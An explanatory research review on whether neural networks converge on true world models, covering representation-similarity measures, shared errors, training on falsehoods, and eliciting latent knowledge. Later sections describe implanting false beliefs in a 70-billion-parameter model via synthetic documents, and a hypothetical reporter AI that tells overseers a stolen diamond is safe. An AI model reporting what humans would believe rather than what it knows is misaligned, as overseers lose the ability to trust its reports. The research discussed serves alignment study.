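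Even with the other two causes, networks can fit the same data with different internal representations, and a very large network has room for needlessly complicated ones. A simplicity bias would rule out most of these, making networks more likely to agree, but the representation they share could still be false. To argue that it is true, Huh and colleagues also rely on the claim that the laws of nature are simple.

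In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show how a bias can produce agreement by itself. They repeatedly trained small linear networks to compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs of networks agreed closely on the distances between items, however much data they had. With the penalty, pairs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. The penalty added no information about the world and only led the networks to the same one of many equally good solutions.

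Huh and colleagues also prove that certain networks converge in an idealized world where every event has exactly one image and one caption. These networks learn to measure the similarity of two events by how much more often they occur close together than they would by chance. In this world, images of rain and umbrellas occur together exactly as often as the words do, so an image network and a text network learn the same similarities. Even then, the networks agree only on which events occur together, not on which one causes the other. Real images and texts, however, don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a picture.

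### Two ways to measure agreement

Researchers usually can't compare two networks' internal numbers directly, because each network arranges them differently. They compare the distances between items instead. Suppose two networks each place six items along a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Apple | Pear | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 4 | 5 |

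Every item has the same nearest neighbor in both networks, so the networks' neighbor agreement is 100%. But network A puts the fruit close to the animals, while network B puts the vehicles close to the animals. The correlation between the two networks' 15 distances is −0.11, so their overall patterns of distances don't match.

A common measure of the overall pattern is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items and ranges from 0 to 1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function from the same essential features and still have a CKA near zero. This can happen if one network holds many copies of one feature and the other holds many copies of another.

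Huh and colleagues mainly measured agreement by comparing nearest neighbors. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and found each image's ten nearest neighbors in a vision network and its caption's ten nearest neighbors in a language model. The score is the average share of neighbors that the two lists have in common. Better language models agreed more with vision networks, but the highest score was only about 0.16. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences.

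### The dispute over what converges

In February 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can appear more alike by chance. CKA similarity scores tend to be higher for networks with more internal numbers per item, even if the networks are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so they have more chances of a high score.

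To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and recalculated the highest score many times. They took the level that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed as the new zero:

corrected score = (raw score − chance level) / (1 − chance level).

For example, a raw score of 0.50 with a chance level of 0.20 becomes 0.375. Raw scores below the chance level become zero.

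Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbor agreement and ability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbors but not on the overall pattern of distances.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues questioned how much the agreement about neighbors means in *Back into Plato's Cave* (April 2026). Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbor of a car may be any other car, because nothing closer is available. With millions of images, a vision network might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car in any pose. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, agreement between vision networks and language models on the ten nearest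 neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Vision networks still agreed well with each other at this size, as did language models. The two types of network therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Neighbor agreement is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these differences, the paper compared networks by their minimum spanning trees, which are global but don't depend on exact distances. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length. In the example above, both networks' trees link cat with dog, apple with pear, and car with truck. Network A's tree also links dog with apple and pear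 with car, while network B's links dog with car and truck with apple. The trees therefore share three of their five links.

Across the same 204 pairs of networks, this overlap generally grew with network size, even after correction. You et al. then gave less credit for a shared neighbor or link if its distance differed between the two networks.

| Credit for a match when distances differ by 10% | Share of neighbor agreement left | Share of tree overlap left |
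|---|---|---|
| 91% | 86% | 83% |
| 39% | 39% | 35% |
| Almost none | 6% | 6% |

Stricter rules were bound to lower the scores, but they also weakened the scores' growth with network size. In their study, You and colleagues concluded that networks converge on how items are connected, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the items are.

In October, Shi and colleagues challenged both accounts. They found that about 88% of the tree links shared by vision and language networks join an item to its nearest neighbor, as all three shared links do in the example. Tree overlap is therefore mostly another measure of neighbor agreement and adds little evidence of global convergence.

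Their objection to the correction is that CKA's chance level can grow with network size faster than the raw score does. Suppose a larger network has a raw score of 0.55 and a chance level of 0.30. Its corrected score is 0.357, which is below the smaller network's 0.375, although its raw score is higher. Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models:

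| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

These results use the highest score over all pairs of layers, as Gröger and colleagues did. When Shi and colleagues compared only the middle layers or only the last layers, the correction did not reverse the trend in any family. So the global trend may disappear because the correction is applied to a maximum over layers. But they had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few to rule out chance. A different way of scaling the networks' internal numbers also reversed the BLOOMZ trend in the middle layers, for both CKA and neighbor agreement. It is still unclear whether the overall pattern converges, and even the trend in neighbor agreement depends somewhat on technical choices.

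Agreement also depends on the quality of the captions. Koepke and colleagues had found that, on several tests of knowledge and reasoning, the newest language models no longer followed the trend of more capable models agreeing more with vision networks. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trend continues when the captions are detailed and accurate. The correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its neighbor agreement with a vision network was 0.66 with such captions and 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. Neighbor agreement between image and text networks rose above 0.3, still well below the value of about 0.5 that they found between two networks of the same kind.

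### Agreement on errors

Agreement is evidence of truth only if networks are less likely to agree when they are wrong than when they are right. Suppose two networks each get 80% of multiple-choice questions right, with five options per question. If their errors are independent and random, they agree on the right answer to 64% of questions and on a wrong answer to 1%, so an answer they agree on is right about 98% of the time. But if they fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong option on 87% of them, an answer they agree on is right about 82% of the time, barely more often than one network's answer alone.

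*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the majority often chose a different answer.

Separately developed models can share mistakes as well as knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer. This may be partly because the questions that good models still get wrong tend to be misleading. These results concern the models' answers, not their internal representations.

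A simplicity bias can cause networks to make the same errors. The networks that Shah and colleagues studied, for example, all relied on the same simple but unreliable feature. A shared bias leads networks to agree on the truth if it is simple, but on a shortcut if the shortcut is simpler.

The images and captions in these experiments aren't independent either. People usually write captions while looking at the pictures, and they choose which pictures to take and what to mention. A vision network and a language model may therefore agree because both have learned how people categorize the world. These categories often follow real differences between things, but we can't tell from the agreement alone when they do.

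### What a shared representation is about

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that similarity between networks doesn't settle what their representations are about. The argument uses a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active whenever a dog is present, but also when a horse appears in poor light. It could represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it could correctly represent "dog, or horse in poor light". The correlation between the state and its causes doesn't favor either reading.

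Measures of agreement don't show which features led two networks to agree. If most photographs of cows show grass and most captions about cows mention fields, two networks may group these items together because of the animal or because of the setting, and the measured overlap between their nearest neighbors would be the same in either case.

Landau and Keren favor theories on which what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it. For example, a state represents dogs if it has the function of helping the system respond successfully to dogs. They accept that a network could acquire such functions through training, and they recommend studying how its parts affect one another.

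*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared networks by the internal directions that make them more likely to produce each word or class. A single rotation approximately matched one network's directions to another's, even for words the researchers hadn't used to find the rotation. The researchers then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both images and text. The second model named a different object in that region. This is better evidence of shared meaning than neighbor agreement, because the direction affects what the model does. But the second model had also learned from text, so the two models got much of their meaning from the same source.

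The argument doesn't rule out a true world model, since a network's states can match the structure of the real process even if philosophers disagree about what those states mean. But similarity measures only compare networks with each other, so to find out whether either network matches the world, researchers need to compare it with something outside both.

### Agreement between independent measurements

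Agreement between networks would be stronger evidence of truth if the networks had different designs, learned from instruments with different sources of error, and also agreed on a quantity that researchers can check, such as a distance or an energy. A shared mistake would then be an unlikely explanation for the agreement. Scientific data come closer to meeting these conditions than captioned photographs do.

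*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read molecules as strings of symbols, while others used the positions of atoms in space. These two kinds of model agreed more about small molecules than Huh and colleagues' vision and language networks did about images. Models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately were more similar to the best model, which supports the idea that accuracy and agreement rise together.

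However, the strings and positions are not independent measurements, because for the small molecules in the test, the string contains most of the information in the positions. The models that use atomic positions also learned mostly from energies calculated with density functional theory, an approximate method, so they could share its errors. On familiar materials, models trained on the same data were more alike than models with the same design.

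The results for unfamiliar inputs show more clearly that networks can agree and still be wrong. When the researchers tested the materials models on large molecules unlike those in their training data, nearly all of them performed poorly, but their representations were very similar and lacked information needed to describe the molecules. The models were less accurate on these molecules than on familiar materials, yet their representations were more alike.

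Astronomy offers more independent measurements, since different telescopes can observe the same galaxy. For this reason, *The Platonic Universe* (2025) proposed it as a natural test. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026), Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues ran a demanding version of the test with 36 models. They mostly gave each model images of the same galaxies from two surveys, but sometimes compared its response to an image with a representation of the galaxy's spectrum (its light split by wavelength). All 139 comparisons showed more neighbor agreement than chance would produce.

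They then tested whether this agreement carried over to redshift, the amount a galaxy's light has been stretched on its way to us, which indicates the galaxy's distance. They fitted a linear formula that estimates redshift from a model's internal numbers for one survey, then applied it to the same model's numbers for the other survey.

| Where they applied the formula | R² for redshift |
|---|---|
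| Same survey | 0.50 on average |
| Other survey | Below zero in every case (median −1.43) |

An R² below zero means the estimates were less accurate than guessing the average redshift for every galaxy. Neighbor agreement also did not predict which models would do better on the other survey.

The models may still have had a true representation of redshift. The formula worked within each survey, so the information was there, and a suitable translation between the two sets of internal numbers might make the formula work on both. But the neighbor agreement seems to have had little to do with redshift, since most of it remained when the researchers removed the effects of brightness, color and redshift. The agreement reflects some real similarity between galaxies that appears through different instruments, but nobody yet knows what it is.

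## What networks learn from text that contains falsehoods

Language models learn from what people write, rather than from measurements as models of galaxies do. The process that produces their data therefore includes people's beliefs as well as the things they write about. Someone who thinks the Moon landing was a hoax writes different sentences from someone who doesn't, and a model that predicts both writers well has to reproduce both views. Its world model could accurately represent what each writer believes without accurately representing what happened on the Moon.

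### Why truth might still win

Those who think simple functions are more likely to be true can reply that true statements fit together because they all describe the same world, so a few rules can generate many of them. Mistakes vary much more, so they should take more bits to describe.

Suppose a text answers 1,000 multiplication problems twice, once correctly and once with one of ten equally common errors. A rule for multiplication produces all the correct answers, and its length doesn't depend on the number of problems. Specifying each error takes about 3.3 more bits (log₂10), or about 3,300 bits in total. By the logic of the two-part code, a network with limited capacity or training might learn the rule but not the errors. But if the errors all came from the same mistake, a second short rule would produce all the wrong answers, and a bias toward simplicity would no longer favor the correct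 ones.

*Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* describes language models as keeping only the information in their training data that is relevant to their objective. For a model trained to predict text, common errors are relevant. If the text about multiplication gives the correct answer half the time, the best predictor assigns that answer a probability of 50%, even when the errors vary. Any stronger preference for the truth would have to come from the network's biases or limitations.

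### Correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) looked for such a preference by training transformers from scratch on mathematics problems. In the main collection, each of 5,000 problems appeared with one correct and one incorrect worked solution. For example, one problem might be to simplify 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x*, which equals 2*x* + 15. In one version, the incorrect solutions contained random errors, which might lead to an answer of 2*x* + 11. In another, the incorrect solutions to all problems of the same type contained the same mistake, such as treating *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c*, which gives 2*x* + 5.

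Comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one incorrect solution can be a very misleading test of whether a network favors the truth. If half the solutions in the training text are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten errors, a network that only copies these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error 5%. The correct solution is then more probable in every comparison, by ten to one, even though the network has no bias toward correct solutions.

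Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with all the incorrect solutions that the error generator could produce. The correct solution's share is its probability divided by the total probability of all the solutions, including the correct one. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would assign the correct solution a share of 50%. The table shows the results for random errors. In the second collection, each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or an incorrect solution.

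| Parameters | Comparisons won against one error, main collection | Correct share, main collection | Correct share, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 59.4% |

At 86 million parameters, the networks had a modest preference for correct solutions. The smaller networks' low shares could reflect weak arithmetic rather than a preference for errors, because a network that hasn't learned the arithmetic spreads its probability over many wrong answers. In a related test, the smallest networks scored only 64.1% even after training on correct solutions alone.

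The preference adds very little to the network's loss. If the correct answer appears half the time and the network gives it a probability of 59%, the loss is only about 0.02 bits per answer higher than if the network copied the frequencies exactly. The preference also persisted when there were four random errors for every correct solution. The 86-million-parameter networks gave the correct one a probability of 36.1%, whereas copying the frequencies would have given it 20%.

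Consistent false rules did much better than random errors. In the main collection, networks preferred the correct solution in between 43.5% and 48.8% of comparisons, and Krestnikov attributes the result being below 50% to the incorrect solutions being slightly shorter. The networks' preferences also closely followed how often each rule appeared in training. When the false rule produced 60% of the solutions, the smallest networks preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and when it produced 80%, they preferred it in 90%. These comparisons are fair because each problem had only one incorrect solution. Networks trained on Wikipedia paragraphs with consistently swapped names also showed no preference for the true version.

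The one exception was a separate experiment with a false rule that stored a single constant. The correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and higher in smaller networks. Krestnikov doesn't know which property of that rule put it at a disadvantage.

Even a network with no preference for truth can often answer correctly. People usually want its most probable answer, and if errors vary enough, that answer will be the correct one. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter networks write their own solutions, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with consistent errors.

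### Errors that a network can predict

Krestnikov also trained networks with up to 3.08 billion parameters on errors that followed a pattern. The false answer to a multiplication problem was the correct product plus one of ten fixed numbers, chosen by the last digit of one of the numbers being multiplied. The table gives the correct answer's share, which would be between 50% and 51.3% if a network only copied the frequencies in its training text.

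| Errors in the training text | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One consistent rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Chosen by one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

The preference for correct answers didn't grow with network size over this range, and it disappeared when the network could predict the errors. But a share below 50% doesn't show that the networks preferred the false rule. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer was still nearly twice as probable as the false answer that the digit selected. The networks may just have been less confident about the correct answer and spread more probability over the other errors.

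Another version chose the error by adding up all the numbers in the problem and taking a remainder. This rule also has a short description, but the networks never learned it, and the correct answer kept a share of 53% to 56%. That version used a longer list of errors, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result resembles the earlier ones for parity. The outcome here depended on whether the network could learn to predict the errors, which fits the conditional view better than the claim that truth has a general advantage.

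In the latest version of the paper, from November 2026, Krestnikov withdraws three claims from the first version: that the preference for truth grows with the description length of the false rules, that consistent errors fall below chance, and that the effect is present at every size. The first claim relied on comparisons between the correct solution and single errors. When the number of false rules rose from two to ten, the smallest networks' success in these comparisons rose from 79.1% to 90.1%, but the correct solution's total share fell from 47.8% to 38.7%.

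The experiments also don't show that compression causes the preference that remains. A predictable error takes fewer bits to store, so compression could explain why such errors compete better, but Krestnikov didn't measure compression separately from predictability. The networks were also far smaller than today's leading models and learned a narrow kind of mathematics, in which a false rule has few other facts to contradict.

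### Falsehoods that conflict with other knowledge

Defenders of the view that truth compresses better can argue that real falsehoods have more to contradict. Krestnikov added steps that checked the false results against other kinds of problem. The share of comparisons in which the smallest networks preferred the correct solution rose from 47.2% to 70.9%, and for the 86-million-parameter networks it rose from 51.4% to 60.5%. These results fit the defenders' argument, but Krestnikov measured only comparisons with single errors, which can exaggerate a preference.

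Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on falsehoods after it had already learned a great deal about the world. For each false claim, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook pages, and mixed them with an equal number of web pages. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven.

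The models relied on most of the false claims in such tasks. They usually continued to do so even after instructions to reason from first principles, or after four rounds of argument with another model. In a test with a different model, longer reasoning also made almost no difference. But claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance used that law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when the researchers asked for a critique of a text about it.

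Fitting together therefore seems to protect truths somewhat, at least against falsehoods that conflict with much of what a model has learned. It protects them much less against a plausible error about a golfer's career or the chemistry of Roman concrete. The experiment also favored the truth, because the model had learned the real facts before it saw the false documents.

### How a marker of truth arises

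Falsehoods in text can also make it useful for a network to track what is true. In many language models, a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones across a range of topics. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that this happens because true statements tend to appear together, and so do false ones. Someone who has just written that the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat.

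Suppose each text contains two statements, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. In half the texts both are correct, and in the other half both are random. A network that has memorized the facts but ignores whether the first statement is correct gives the correct second statement a probability of about 50%. A network that checks the first statement can save about one bit per text. If 99% of the texts are correct, it saves only 0.08 bits.

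Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial texts of this kind. When 99% of the texts were correct, a one-layer network memorized the facts within about 1,000 training steps but didn't begin to separate true from false until about step 7,500. It did so by comparing the answer it predicted with the one in the text. When the two matched, its internal signals largely canceled, and a standard step that rescales the smaller signals that remained made the next prediction more confident. Networks in which all weights were trained never learned this distinction when every training text was correct, so they needed some falsehoods to learn it.

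There is some evidence that larger models also use such a marker. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, putting two false sentences before a question, rather than two true ones, made the correct answer about 4.6 times less probable. When Ravfogel and colleagues shifted the model's activations from the average for false statements toward the average for true ones, the correct answer tended to become more probable again.

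The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of labeled news articles, about 2% of the events were marked as certainly false, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But this label covers events that an article says did not happen, such as a strike that workers called off, so an article can report many of them without saying anything false.

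In the artificial texts, the true answer was also the most frequent one. A marker learned this way would label a widely repeated falsehood as true. Results from Slocum and colleagues support this concern. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most of the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false, except when the claims were obviously false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, probes trained specifically to detect implanted falsehoods caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones.

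### Knowing the truth and reporting it

A network that represents the truth may still not report it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor works out what a camera will show, and its reporter uses the predictor's internal states to answer people's questions. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to know the right answers.

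The reporter could learn to translate the predictor's internal states into human terms, which Christiano and colleagues call direct translation. Or it could infer what a person watching the video would believe, which they call human simulation. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and covers the camera with a picture of it. The predictor has to represent the picture to predict what the camera will show, so a direct translator can report that the diamond is gone, while a human simulator reports that it is safe. Both give the right answers in the training situations, so which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias. If people make mistakes in the training answers, human simulation fits the data better.

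Christiano and colleagues point out that direct translation can become more complicated as the predictor grows, so a simplicity bias may not favor it. A translator seems simpler than a human simulator because it only has to capture how the predictor represents the things people ask about, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world. But a larger predictor might represent a room in terms of atoms, or even the fields that physicists use to describe particles. The translator would then need a long rule to find the people in the room, while the simulator's model of human understanding would stay the same size.

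Suppose human simulation takes 1 billion bits, and translation takes 1 bit for every 100 bits in the predictor. Translation is simpler with a predictor of 10 billion bits, since it takes 100 million bits, but human simulation is simpler with a predictor of 1 trillion bits, where translation takes 10 billion. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* explains that reasoning toward an answer independently may be much simpler than finding the right way to extract it from the predictor, so the reporter may simulate a human even if it has no wish to please people.

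This argument shows that a simplicity bias could favor false reports even if the predictor's world model is true, but it doesn't show how likely this is. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the physics example isn't particularly realistic, and they were looking for training methods that would work even in the worst case. The argument also concerns the length of each reporter's description, not how easily gradient descent finds that reporter. If the predictor already represents the answer in an accessible form, translation might be easier to learn, however long its description is.

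One possible remedy is to penalize the reporter for how much computation it does. A human simulator has to reason from the video each time, while a translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. This helps only if the training questions require difficult reasoning, since on easy questions the simulator may still need less computation. Christiano and colleagues thought this approach more promising than penalizing complexity but did not resolve whether it works. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding a reporter for being useful to a second AI system, because direct translation seems to put information in an especially simple and useful form. It also describes how a disguised bad reporter could defeat a different safeguard while remaining simpler than a translator.

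*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model on answers judged under several levels of oversight, then asking it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. This is meant to get the model to use knowledge that ordinary evaluators couldn't check. But the model could instead learn to simulate a more careful person, who might still miss things the model knows.

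### Attempts to extract what models know

Experiments suggest that language models often contain correct answers they don't give. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work in which linear probes recovered correct answers from models' activations even when the models' outputs were wrong. Finding the right probe is harder when nobody knows the answers.

Some methods look for consistent labels or internal directions, for example by giving a statement and its negation opposite values. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for consistent labels that help predict one another. In one test, the models judged which of two blog posts was written by a man, a task they could do much better than people. The method made better use of this ability than prompting with unreliable human labels did. But it did no better than guessing when the researchers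 defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The method could bring out a distinction that was already prominent in the model, but not an arbitrary one.

Truth isn't always the most prominent distinction. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no labels and methods that learn from easier questions with known answers, much as the reporter does in the diamond example. When they added a character who agreed at random with one of two solutions to a math problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points.

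Canavan and colleagues also used political statements labeled by both accuracy and political leaning. Nearly all the methods, when used to judge whether a statement was correct, gave answers that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. Consistency can't rule out this mistake, because a statement and its negation can have opposite political leanings as well as opposite truth values. Combining methods helped in some tests, but none worked reliably in all of them. These experiments used models from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people most need these methods for questions whose answers they can't check.
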